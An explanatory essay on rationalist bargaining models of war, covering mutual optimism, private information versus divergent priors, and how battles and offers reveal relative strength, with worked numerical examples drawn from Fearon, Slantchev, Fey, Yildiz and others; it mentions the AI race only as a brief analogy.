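# How fighting and racing reveal relative strength: bargaining models of war and the competition in AI

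## How can two rivals both expect to win?

Bargaining models of war are theories in political science that treat war as a form of negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, usually territory or influence. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, and both suffer losses if they fight. The same reasoning applies to races, in which rivals spend heavily to reach a prize first. A current example is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI).

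The models start from the puzzle of why states fight when they could agree to the same outcome without the losses. Suppose a war ends with one side holding two thirds of a disputed province. Had both sides agreed to that division at the outset, each would hold the same land and neither would have suffered the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treats this waste as the central thing a theory of war has to explain. He argues that a state's expectation of gaining more from a war than it loses is not enough to explain the war, because the state would gain even more from an agreement that gave it the same result without the losses. Races raise the same difficulty, since two laboratories race towards the same technology even though hurrying hurts both and some division of the proceeds should leave both better off.

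The best-known explanation comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote in *The Causes of War* that wars "usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." The least a state will accept in talks depends on what it expects to win by force. If both states expect to win a great deal, there may be no settlement that both would accept, and one of them eventually tries to take by force what it could not get by negotiation.

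### The bargaining range

Fearon's model makes the argument exact. Suppose A and B can fight a war over a prize worth 1. A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both sides prefer any division that gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB to war. This interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

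Fearon illustrates this with two players who can split $100 between them or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The model assumes that the players can divide the prize finely. Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided, but Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts that they might otherwise have fought over.

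So far both sides have agreed on p, but they may not. Suppose the prize is worth 100, fighting costs each side 10, and A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning while B thinks it has a 60% chance. A then expects fighting to be worth 70 − 10 = 60, and B expects it to be worth 60 − 10 = 50. Neither will accept a settlement worth less to it than fighting, and since 60 and 50 add up to 110, no division of the prize satisfies both. At least one side must be overestimating its chances, because their true chances cannot add up to 130%, but neither can tell from these numbers which side it is.

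Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. It eliminates the bargaining range only when the excess over 100% is larger than the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize. In the example, the excess is 0.3 and the costs are 0.2, so there is no deal. If A had put its chance at 55% instead of 70%, the excess would have been only 0.15. A would then have demanded at least 45 and B at least 50, so any settlement that gave A between 45 and 50 would have suited both.

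Bargaining can fail even when one side expects to lose. If A puts its chance of winning at 85% and B puts its own at 40%, their minimum demands are 75 and 30, which add up to more than the 100 there is to divide. They can't settle because B thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, while A thinks B's chance is only 15%.

These calculations assume that each side cares only about the average outcome. Most leaders would presumably rather keep half of something for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing, and Fearon points out that this risk aversion widens the bargaining range. If both sides are risk-averse and agree about the odds, a deal exists even when war costs nothing.

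Caution can offset some of the rivals' optimism. A common way to represent caution is to value an outcome at its square root. A prize of 100 is then worth 10 units of satisfaction, and a 70% chance of winning it is worth 7, the same as a certain 49. A 60% chance is worth the same as a certain 36. If fighting has no costs, two risk-neutral rivals with these beliefs would demand 70 and 60, so they could not reach a deal. Two cautious rivals would demand only 49 and 36, which leaves 15 to spare. If their estimates rise to 80% and 70%, they would demand 64 and 49, which add up to 113, so they could no longer reach a deal. With this utility and no costs, two equally confident rivals can settle as long as each puts its own chance of winning at no more than about 71%.

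Caution therefore widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, as the costs of fighting do, but optimism can still eliminate that range. If a leader enjoys a gamble, the range is narrower than the costs alone would make it. Fearon thinks such leaders are rare, with Hitler as a possible exception.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Two rivals can hold incompatible estimates of their chances of winning for two reasons. One is private information, which is something a side knows about its own strength or costs that its rival does not. The other is divergent priors, which are different starting beliefs about the same odds that do not come from different information. If each government could read the other's secret files, a disagreement caused by private information should disappear, but one caused by divergent priors would remain.

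Fearon illustrates private information with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to nearly 150%. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia than Russia had about Japan's, and Japanese leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. The Russians, believing they held a commanding position, made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the talks of 1903.

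The better-informed side has trouble convincing its rival with ordinary statements, because a state that wants a good bargain also has a reason to lie. A weak state gains if its rival thinks it is strong, and a state planning an attack gains if its rival does not know about the plan. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The Russian warning was sincere, but it changed little in Berlin because Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

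Formal models represent overconfidence as divergent priors, and Blainey leaned towards this explanation. He blamed optimism on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", patriotic fervour, and advisers who agree with their leaders. Fearon adds that war is so complicated that competent analysts may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He counts neither explanation as fully rational, because he follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an uncertain event. Probably no general staff has met this standard, but it lets us ask how much of the problem would remain if nobody made mistakes.

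### What the other side's willingness to fight reveals

The political scientists Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that two rational rivals will not fight just because private information has made both optimistic. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody pays anything.

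If Alice considered only her own die, she would play with a 4, 5 or 6, since those numbers beat an average roll, and so would Bob. But Alice can infer that if Bob is willing to play, he must have at least a 4, so her own 4 can at best tie. She should decline with a 4, and so should Bob. A willing opponent must then have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and both should decline with that too. If both play only with a 6, they always tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever plays, whatever the roll.

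The general proof works the same way. For both sides to choose war, each must expect, on average over all the situations in which war would break out, to get at least as much from fighting, after its own costs, as from the settlement. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. Adding their requirements together therefore means that 1 must be at least as large as 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. A rational general who sees that the enemy is also eager to fight should conclude that he has overrated his own army or underrated the enemy's. Fey and Ramsay find that the result also holds under some kinds of irrationality, including when leaders ignore unpleasant news.

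Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the dice game leaves out what makes a crisis dangerous, because Alice can always walk away and Bob has to accept it. In Fey and Ramsay's model, too, either state can choose a settlement whose terms are already fixed, even if its rival would do better by fighting. Slantchev and Tarar give the case of two states that each have an even chance of victory and would each bear war costs of a quarter of the prize, so war is worth a quarter of the prize to each. If the fixed settlement gives one state four fifths and the other one fifth, the second would rather fight, but in the model it cannot. Peace results from the first state's ability to impose the settlement, not from either state's beliefs.

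Another dispute concerns what a rival can learn from eagerness to bet or fight. A person who offers to bet reveals confidence, since a pessimist has no reason to bet. A state that threatens war may be strong, or it may be weak and hoping for a concession, so its rival cannot conclude from the threat that it is confident.

In their own account, war comes from a gamble, which can be shown with numbers like those above. A can make B only one offer, the prize is worth 100, and war costs each side 10. B knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. A thinks the two are equally likely. Even a strong B would accept 60, which would leave A with 40. Only a weak B would accept 30, which would leave A with 70. If a strong B refused that offer, A would have to fight and could expect only 20. The low offer is therefore worth 45 to A on average, more than the 40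 it would keep by offering 60. A makes the low offer, and war follows if B is strong. A would offer 60 only if it thought the chance of a strong B was above 60%.

Fey and Ramsay object to this kind of explanation. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong and would gladly offer 60. A is therefore no longer optimistic just before the war, and the two sides fight only because the model doesn't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if there are three or more levels of strength, A may still be optimistic after a refusal and make another offer that is too low. Moreover, if A could postpone war indefinitely by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything.

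In a rejoinder, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) allow either side to start a war and still deny that mutual optimism is the cause. They reserve the term for cases in which the two sides' values for fighting add up to more than the prize, a stricter test than whether their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100%. The gamble just described fails this test. A rates its own chance at 45%, the average of 30% and 60%, so fighting is worth 35 to A and 60 to a strong B, a total of 95 for a prize of 100. A deal existed that both preferred to war, and A passed it up in the hope of a better one. Fey and Ramsay compare the situation to an office shared by two students. The light is often on when both are in, but either student can switch it on alone.

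Much of this exchange is about terminology. On the substance, Slantchev and Tarar seem right that in real crises one side cannot decline a war on terms of its choosing, and that bluffing makes a rival's confidence hard to read. But an important part of Fey and Ramsay's argument still holds. A rational rival should treat the other's readiness to fight as evidence, and the less likely that readiness is to be a bluff, the more the rival should lower its own optimism. If two rivals stay confident even though each can see that the other is not bluffing, missing information is probably not the only reason. Rivals with divergent priors do not make this adjustment. A believes that B is mistaken, sees B's eagerness to fight as part of the same mistake, and may even welcome the chance to prove B wrong.

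Bargains can also fail because one side will later have the power to break them, a commitment problem that Powell (2006) traces to large and rapid shifts in power. But where optimism is the obstacle, it may not have to shrink very far. The rivals at 70% and 60% would reach the edge of a deal if each lowered its estimate by five points, to 65% and 55%, because their demands would then add up to exactly 100. For the reasons already given, argument is unlikely to lower their estimates, but events might. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) argues that wars end when the opponents have learned enough about each other, usually well before either collapses. However, *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) finds that news from the battlefield can for a time make a settlement less likely. Can a war or a race shrink the rivals' optimism before it is decided, while there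 is still something left to divide?

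## How does fighting teach rivals their relative strength?

Wagner (2000) argues in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they can still fight. Fearon's model instead treats a war as a single lottery in which the winner takes everything. Wagner concludes that war is part of the bargaining that leads to a settlement, so a theory of war has to explain why states must fight before they can agree.

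The lottery can represent a fight to the finish, which follows if a state refuses the only offer it will ever get. It can also represent the settlement and losses that the states expect before the war starts. According to Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of student notes that quotes the article at length, Wagner objects that this second kind of lottery does not explain where the expectations come from.

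Wagner's answer draws on the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who distinguished absolute war, in which one side tries to disarm the other, from the limited wars that states usually fight. Limited fighting can change what the enemy expects from an absolute war. Each side has its own theory of how an absolute war would end, and Wagner compares limited fighting to an experiment that tests these theories against each other. The two sides can stop fighting as soon as they have seen enough to agree.

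### How many battles does it take?

Of the earlier rivals, A gives itself a 70% chance of winning, while its opponent gives itself 60% and so puts A's chance at 40%. These estimates of A's chance are 30 points apart, and the rivals can settle once the gap is no larger than the total cost of fighting, which is 20 points. Suppose they now fight a series of battles, and A's chance of winning is the same in each battle but unknown to both sides.

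How fast the rivals learn depends on how firmly each side holds its estimate of A's chance of winning a battle. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a chance with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of past wins and defeats. If A's belief is Beta(7, 3), A treats its 70% as if it came from seven wins and three defeats. B's belief about A's chance is Beta(4, 6), as if B had watched A win four battles and lose six. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, each new battle adds one to the wins or one to the defeats.

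Suppose A wins the first battle. A's estimate of its own chance rises from 7/10 to 8/11, or about 73%, and B's estimate of A's chance rises from 4/10 to 5/11, or about 45%. B's estimate moves further because the result surprised B more, so the gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to about 27. If A had lost, A's estimate would have fallen to about 64% and B's to about 36%, and the gap would have shrunk by the same amount.

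After k battles, of which A has won w, A's estimate is (7 + w)/(10 + k) and B's is (4 + w)/(10 + k). The difference, 3/(10 + k), does not depend on w, so the disagreement shrinks at the same speed whoever wins. It falls from 30 percentage points before the first battle to 25 after two battles and 20 after five, when they can settle.

The results do matter for the terms. This is what the two sides believe after five battles, and the share of the prize that A gets if they settle then:

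| Battles A has won | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | A's share in the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 27% | 37 |
| 1 | 53% | 33% | 43 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 50 |
| 3 | 67% | 47% | 57 |
| 4 | 73% | 53% | 63 |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 70 |

Each victory improves A's settlement terms by nearly seven points, but no run of victories brings the settlement sooner, because its timing depends only on the number of battles fought.

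If A has won three of five battles, A puts its chance of winning at 67% and B puts its own at 53%, so they settle while both still expect to win.

Firmer beliefs take longer to shift. Suppose A's belief is Beta(70, 30) and B's is Beta(40, 60). The averages are the same as before, so the two sides make the same initial demands, but each now holds its belief as firmly as if it had seen a hundred battles. The disagreement after k battles is 0.3 × 100/(100 + k), which falls to 0.2 only after fifty battles, ten times as many as when the beliefs were a tenth as firm. In general, the number of battles is n(d/c − 1), where n is the number of imaginary battles behind each belief, d is the initial disagreement and c is the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize. Halving the cost in the original example, from 20% to 10% of the prize, would raise the number of battles from five to twenty. Less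 costly wars should therefore last longer, because the disagreement must shrink further before the two sides settle.

The example treats the chance of winning a battle as the chance of winning the war. In a long war, a modest edge in each battle grows into a much larger one. Suppose a side wins the war once it is five victories ahead. If A wins 70% of battles, it wins the war almost 99% of the time, and if it wins 40% of them, it wins the war about 12% of the time. If one rival were certain of the first battle odds and the other of the second, they would disagree by 87 points about A's chance of winning the war, rather than 30, so real rivals would probably need more than five battles to come within reach of a deal.

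The result about timing also depends on the two sides changing their beliefs equally slowly. Suppose A's belief about its own chance of winning is Beta(70, 30) and B's belief about A's chance is still Beta(4, 6). If A then loses five times in a row, A's estimate falls only from 70% to 67%, while B's falls from 40% to 27%, so their disagreement grows from 30 points to 40.

### Rivals who start from different beliefs

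The published model closest to this example is in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004). Each battle moves the front one step towards victory for one side or the other, so the front follows a random walk. The two states start with different prior beliefs about who would eventually win. One of them makes offers, and whenever they fail to agree, they fight another battle and both revise their beliefs based on the result. The fighting stops when their beliefs are close enough for an offer to satisfy both.

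Smith and Stam find that states are less likely to fight over a new dispute after a long war than after a short one. If they do fight again, the new war tends to be shorter when the old one was long and costly. The Beta example shows why we might expect this. Suppose two pairs of rivals both started with the beliefs above, but one pair stopped after five battles and the other after twenty. The first pair's beliefs are still 20 points apart, and the second pair's only 10. If fighting over a new dispute would cost 15 in total, the first pair must fight five more battles before they can settle, while the second pair can settle at once. This explanation holds only if neither side's strength has changed much since the last war.

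Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object to starting from divergent priors because it is unclear what those priors represent. They argue that if two governments see the world differently because of their education, culture or experience, then they have different information, and a theorist should model it as information. Any other source of the difference is hard to identify. Explaining war by divergent priors seems to them little better than saying that nations fight because they like to.

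They also argue that rivals can draw different lessons from the same event without having different priors. Suppose six scenarios are equally likely, and A wins a war only in scenarios 1 and 2. Scenario 2 is the true one. A's information has narrowed the possibilities to scenarios 2, 5 and 6, and B's has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one third. Then both learn that scenario 3 is false. A had already ruled it out and stays at one third, but B has only two scenarios left and now puts A's chance at one half. Their estimates now differ, even though both are rational and started from the same prior. The rivals would agree again if they learned enough.

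The example shows that two sides can disagree even after receiving the same news, but their disagreement doesn't lead to war. B now rates A's chances higher than A does. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to only 83%, so they would have no trouble settling. Fey and Ramsay accept that common priors make it hard to explain why rational states would fight when both know that a better alternative exists, and they see this as a reason to look for a fuller explanation.

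In *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) defend divergent priors as a useful way to study how rational actors who disagree might settle their disagreement by fighting. This seems a reasonable defence of the model as a description of learning, though it leaves open where the disagreement came from.

How fast rivals can learn depends on whether they disagree because of stubborn prior beliefs or missing information. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon contrasts Blainey's account with one in which both sides are fully rational. In Blainey's account, each side thinks that its own offers are serious and the other side's are not, and only fighting brings their expectations into line with reality. Fully rational rivals would also learn about the odds from how the other side bargains, so they should settle quickly. If a war drags on through many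 battles whose results both sides can see, stubborn priors are therefore a more plausible explanation than missing information.

### Learning from a refusal

The other family of models starts from private information. The simplest case is the gamble described earlier, in which A made B a single low offer that only a weak B would accept. If A can make another offer after each refusal, it can use what economists call screening, starting low and raising its offer step by step. Weak opponents accept early because they expect to do badly if they fight on, and strong ones hold out.

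In Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model, an attacker does not know the defender's chance of winning a battle. Slantchev (2002) describes the set-up in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*. Only the attacker makes offers, and negotiation alternates with fighting. Each state has limited resources and loses if they fall below a certain level. War can begin because the attacker underestimates the defender, who refuses the offer and fights to show that it need not concede so much. The war ends when the attacker makes an offer good enough for the defender it now thinks it faces, or when one side runs out of resources. The attacker learns about the defender from each battle, but battles also use up the resources needed to keep fighting. Filson and Werner solve only a special case with at most two battles, so their model is of little use for understanding long wars.

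Robert Powell's 2004 model allows many more rounds. The uninformed side, A, also makes all the offers in this model. If B refuses an offer, the states can fight, and each round of fighting carries a fixed risk that one of them collapses. Powell separately analyses uncertainty about the distribution of power and uncertainty about the other side's costs of fighting. In both cases, A makes progressively better offers until B accepts.

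A battle doesn't reveal a rival's costs if both sides already agree on their chances of winning. Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 100, and agree that each has an even chance of winning. War would cost A 10, but A does not know whether it would cost B 5 or 25. Fighting is then worth 45 to B if its costs are low and 25 if they are high. If B refuses an offer of 30, A learns that B's costs are low. If B wins the next battle, A learns nothing, because B had an even chance of winning it whatever its costs. The refusal doesn't change A's prospects, since fighting is still worth 40 to A.

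When A is instead uncertain about B's strength, a victory or a refusal by B is evidence that B is strong, which lowers what A can expect from fighting. In the earlier example, B had either a 70% or a 40% chance of winning, and fighting was worth 20 to A against a strong B and 50 against a weak one. A refusal that revealed a strong B therefore meant that A would have to concede more to settle and would do worse if it fought.

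Powell's model leaves out the good news from the front that real generals look for. As Slantchev points out, the risk of collapse in each round is fixed, so the uninformed side cannot grow more optimistic as the war goes on. It can only raise its offers when the other side rejects them.

*Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) also distinguishes between costs and strength in its model of a government and a rebel group. One side makes offers, and the other has private information about either its costs of fighting or its military strength. If the second side refuses an offer, they fight until one side wins or they reach a stalemate, which leads to a new offer.

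### Battles are hard to fake, and offers are not

In Slantchev's 2003 model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a prize. If one side rejects a proposal, they fight a battle that either side can win, and the winner takes one of a fixed number of military objectives. A side that gains all the objectives wins the war and takes the whole prize.

If both sides know the true odds in battle, they settle at once. Slantchev shows that for every military position there is a proposal that leaves the other side just willing to accept it rather than fight another battle and then make its own proposal. Chance in battle does not cause a war by itself. A side that has just won a battle can ask for more, but it also wants to end its losses from fighting, and when both sides agree about the odds, that is always enough reason to settle.

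Fighting starts when one side does not know the odds. Suppose that B knows whether it is strong but A does not. Slantchev gives a numerical example, worked out in the correction to the article, in which A has six of ten objectives and wins 75% of its battles against a moderately strong B but only 15% against a strong one. A initially believes there is a 10% chance that B is strong.

If A then wins a battle, Bayes' rule lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is strong from 10% to about 2%. If A loses, the estimate rises to about 27%. One defeat is not conclusive, because A would lose a quarter of its battles even against a moderately strong B. After three defeats in a row, A would put the chance at about 81%, and no number of battles could make A certain that B is strong.

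An offer can reveal strength much faster than fighting. In the example, A can propose to keep 35% of the prize, which a moderately strong B accepts and a strong B refuses. A refusal therefore raises the chance that B is strong from 10% to 100%, more than a long series of lost battles could. But if B refuses, A has to fight a battle that it will probably lose. A could instead propose to keep 32%, which either type of B would accept. Proposing to keep 35% is slightly better for A because it yields 34% on average, allowing for the risk of refusal. If A had initially put the chance that B was strong above 30%, it would have proposed to keep 32% at once.

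The refusal is informative because B must then fight another battle, which it is more likely to lose if it is weaker. A therefore learns more from B's willingness to fight than from how the fighting turns out. But B can choose its offers and refusals to influence what A infers, so a weak state can make the same demands as a strong one for a while. Battle results are much harder to fake, because a weak state cannot match a strong one's victories. Slantchev calls the battlefield a noisy but involuntary source of information and the bargaining table a precise but manipulable one.

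He uses this to explain why governments so often put off talks until after an armistice. If proposals can reveal so much, a government with something to hide has good reason not to make any. His model rules out this silence by requiring each side to make a counteroffer after every rejection, and he admits that bargaining reveals as much as it does partly because of this rule. If the two sides refused to talk, they would have to rely more on the battlefield for information, as the states in Smith and Stam's model do.

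### What Slantchev had to correct

The 2003 article contained an error in its main result, Proposition 2, which described how A would learn B's strength in three steps. First, A makes an offer that only a weak B accepts. Second, if B refuses, they fight a battle and B makes the next proposal. A moderately strong B proposes terms that A can accept, while a strong B deliberately asks for too much. Third, after another battle, A knows that B is strong and offers terms to match.

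In a November 2006 note, Slantchev explained the mistake in the original proof. If only a moderately strong B would make a reasonable proposal, then A should conclude from such a proposal that B is only moderately strong, and hold out for better terms. In the original proof, A acted as if B might still be strong and accepted too little. Correcting the mistake makes the honest proposal much less attractive to B. In the numerical example, a moderately strong B gets 26% of the prize if it reveals itself with a proposal that A will accept. If it copies a strong B and demands everything, it can expect 56%, because A will reject the demand, fight a battle and then offer B more than it would have got by revealing itself.

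The outcome then depends on how patient the two sides are, meaning how much they value future benefits compared with present ones. If they are very impatient, a moderately strong B and a strong B both make the same proposal, and A accepts it at once. If they are patient, both make demands that A is sure to reject. In between, the original pattern can still occur, but Slantchev could not show that it always does.

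He maintains that the article's conclusions all stand: fighting and bargaining both reveal information, bargaining reveals more, patient rivals take longer to settle, and rivals settle before they know everything about each other. The correction supports most of this, since A can still learn a lot by making offers and seeing whether B accepts them.

However, the correction weakens one part of the 2003 account, in which a strong state could show its strength by asking for too much. If moderately strong states make the same exaggerated demands, A learns nothing from them. When the rivals are patient, A learns from battles and from B's answers to A's offers, much as in the models of Powell and of Filson and Werner, so letting the informed side make proposals adds less than it first seemed to.

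### Fighting without expecting to win

Slantchev argues, in what he calls the Principle of Convergence, that fighting stops being useful once the two sides can learn nothing more from it, and they can then settle. They need to agree only roughly on how likely the various outcomes are, not on who will win. He contrasts this with an older view in the study of war, that fighting ends only when both sides can see which way it is going.

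He argues that if a state can settle without expecting to lose, it can also start a war without expecting to win. In the earlier gamble, the weak B knows that its chance of victory is only 40%. A has offered B 30, exactly what fighting to the finish is worth to B, but would offer 60 if it came to believe that B was probably strong. Suppose B refuses, fights one battle at a cost of 5, and can still get 30 if the bluff fails. Refusing is better than accepting if there is more than a one in six chance that A's next offer will be 60. B would then go to war even though it expects to lose a fight to the finish, because it hopes to settle before then.

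Uncertainty therefore helps weak states, which can get some of the concessions meant for stronger ones. It hurts strong states because they have to fight to prove their strength when they would much rather show it without fighting. Slantchev infers that powerful states will try to reveal their strength and that weaker ones will resist such openness.

His further claim that mutual optimism may not be very relevant to the causes of war seems too strong, because war happens in his own model only if at least one side is unsure of the odds. He does show that the mistake need not be overconfidence, since A can overestimate B, and B can exploit the error without sharing it. But B is still optimistic about how much A will concede after a battle or two.

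In Slantchev's model, wars last longer when the possible types of B differ more in their ability to win battles, because A gains more by finding out which type it faces. If the types are about equally good, A gains little and the two sides settle early. Patience also prolongs wars, because a side that cares about the distant future will accept greater losses now for a better settlement later. In many other theories of international relations, concern for the future instead helps states cooperate, since they have more to lose from a quarrel.

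## Why can better information fail to bring a settlement?

In the Beta example, every battle shrank the rivals' disagreement, whoever won. Learning went smoothly because neither side knew more than the other and both settled as soon as a deal existed. If one side has private information or hopes for better terms later, more evidence can fail to bring a settlement closer and sometimes pushes it further away.

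### Bad news can make war more likely

Fey returns to the gamble in which A makes B a single offer, but allows many possible levels of strength instead of two. B knows A's true chance of winning, p, while A thinks every value of p between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and that war costs each side 10. If A demands 90 for itself, it offers B 10. If p is below 80%, fighting is worth more than 10 to B, so B refuses and war follows. Whatever A demands, B fights if p is more than 10 points below the demand.

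A has to decide how high to set the threshold, t. If A raises its demand by one point, it earns one more point whenever B still accepts. The probability of that is 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the probability that p is below t. But the higher demand also causes a war in the cases where p lies right at the threshold. A then loses 20 points, the whole cost of the war, because B was indifferent between the offer and fighting. If f(t) is the density of A's belief at the threshold, these gains and losses balance when

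0.2 × f(t) = 1 − F(t).

Before A has any news, f(t) is 1 and F(t) is t, so t is 0.8 and the risk of war is 80%.

Now suppose the two sides first fight a skirmish, which A wins with probability p. The result is a signal, an observable event that is more likely if one side is stronger. If A loses, Bayes' rule turns its flat belief about p into the density 2(1 − p), which puts more weight on low values of p. The condition becomes 0.4(1 − t) = (1 − t)², so t is 0.6. The risk of war is the probability that p is below t, which is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If A wins, the density is 2p and the condition becomes 0.4t = 1 − t², so t is about 0.82. The risk of war is then t², or about 67%.

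| What A has seen | A's demand | B accepts if p is above | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 80% | 80% |
| A defeat | 70 | 60% | 84% |
| A victory | 92 | 82% | 67% |

Either result makes A less uncertain, since the variance of its belief falls from 1/12 to 1/18, but a defeat still raises the risk of war. If A kept demanding 90 after losing, the risk would rise to 96%. A instead cuts its demand to 70, which brings the risk down to 84%. It doesn't cut further because it would then get less in the cases where B would have accepted 70 anyway.

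How much A concedes depends on the cost of war. Fey finds that a defeat raises the risk of war only when the total cost is below a quarter of the prize. When the cost exceeds three quarters of the prize, a victory can raise the risk instead, because it encourages A to ask for more.

Before the skirmish, A is as likely to win it as to lose it, so the average risk afterwards is about 76%, still lower than the 80% without any news. By the same algebra, one skirmish lowers the average risk for any total cost below half the prize. Information therefore helps on average in this model, but it may not help in a particular crisis.

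More skirmishes do not quickly remove the problem. If the total cost of war is 10 instead of 20, the risk of war without news is 90%, and five straight defeats for A raise it to about 95%. Given A's starting belief, the chance of five straight defeats is one in six. Fey shows that for any number of skirmishes, if the cost of war is low enough, the news makes war more likely unless A wins every skirmish. But for any given cost of war, the risk eventually falls to zero as the number of skirmishes grows.

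Fey also checks whether the result depends on his simplifications. If each defeat also reduces A's true chance of winning by a tenth, a defeat still slightly raises the risk at a total cost of 20. Letting A make an offer before the skirmish as well as after it does not help. Only the weakest opponents would accept early, and A would exploit this by demanding more, so in equilibrium every type of B refuses and waits.

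### Each optimist expects the evidence to prove it right

The rivals in Fey's model start with the same beliefs. Rivals with different priors have another reason to delay settlement, because each expects fighting to change the other's estimate more than its own. In the Beta example, A expects to win seven of the next ten battles, which would raise B's estimate of A's chance of winning a battle from 4/10 to 11/20, or 55%. B expects A to win only four, which would lower A's estimate from 7/10 to 11/20.

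Rivals can keep fighting after a deal has become possible because each expects more fighting to improve its terms. Suppose A has won three of the first five battles and would get 57 by settling now. A expects five more battles to raise B's estimate from 47% to 52% and A's share to 59. B expects the same battles to lower A's estimate from 67% to 62% and A's share to 54. Each side therefore expects to gain about 2.5 points by waiting. If the five battles cost each side less than that, both will fight on, although both would prefer settling now to fighting to the finish.

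Yildiz, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), builds a full bargaining model from this idea. Two players divide a prize that shrinks in value with every round of delay. In each round, one of them is picked at random to make an offer, and a player who expects to make most of the offers expects a large share. The players' beliefs about how often they will be picked have the same form as the beliefs in the Beta example. Yildiz proves that they settle at a date both can work out at the start. If they are patient enough, the delay can be arbitrarily long.

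The players settle when learning slows down, which can happen long before their estimates agree. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the prize by 1% and the players start with the beliefs of A and B, so that their disagreement shrinks as it did in the Beta example. Yildiz shows that they settle once the next round would narrow the disagreement by no more than about one percentage point. They therefore settle after six rounds at the latest, when their estimates are still 19 points apart. The disagreement by itself would remain large enough to cause delay until about round 287.

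Firmer beliefs made the fighting last longer in the Beta example, but in Yildiz's model they shorten the delay. If each side held its belief as firmly as if it had seen a hundred battles, the players would settle at once, because neither would expect to change the other's mind soon enough to make waiting worthwhile. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011), a later review, concludes that stubborn optimism alone cannot explain substantial delays, although optimists do put off agreement until the last moment when a deadline is near.

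The difference comes from what happens without an agreement. In Yildiz's model, neither player gets anything unless the other consents, so a player who thinks its rival will never change its mind cannot expect much from holding out. In war, a general who thinks he can win outright does not need to persuade anyone. Yildiz's account of delay therefore fits best where a decisive victory is unlikely, as in the Israeli–Palestinian negotiations he mentions, where each side may hope that the mediator's future proposals will favour it. He also gives the example of a buyer who wants a friend's used car and lets the friend look for other buyers first, so that the friend comes back with more realistic expectations.

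### Accepting an offer reveals weakness

A rival may learn that it is weak and still refuse a good offer, because accepting would reveal how weak it is. Fearon and Jin model a government that makes offers to rebels while fighting them, and show that whether this prolongs the war depends on the kind of private information involved.

The first case is uncertainty about costs. In the earlier example, a low-cost B would accept 45 and a high-cost B would accept 25, while A would give up as much as 60 to avoid fighting either. If A offers 30 and B refuses, A wants to offer 45 straight away. A high-cost B knows this and refuses 30 too, since it will soon get 45. The faster A can make new offers, the less B loses by waiting, so A might as well offer about 45 at the start.

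Economists call this result the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist selling a durable good cannot keep its price high if customers expect it to cut the price soon. In one of Fearon and Jin's numerical examples, a war driven by private costs lasts at most three months if the government makes an offer every month, and at most three days if it makes one every day.

Uncertainty about strength works differently. In the earlier gamble, a strong B needed at least 60 to settle. Fighting a weak B was worth 50 to A, so A would never knowingly give a weak B more than 50. Only a weak B would accept an offer between 50 and 60, and A would then wish it had kept fighting. Fearon and Jin compare this with buying a used car, where the seller's willingness to accept the price is bad news about the car.

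A does not want to hurry through this range of offers, since the deals it would get there are no better than war. Even a small difference in strength greatly lengthens the war. When Fearon and Jin give strong rebels a 51% chance of winning a fight to the finish and weak rebels a 49% chance, instead of 50% for both, the average length of the war rises from about two months to more than four, and the maximum from three months to nine. In another example, the government can never defeat strong rebels, while weak ones would hold out for three years on average. With monthly offers, the war lasts about three and a half years on average and can last more than eight.

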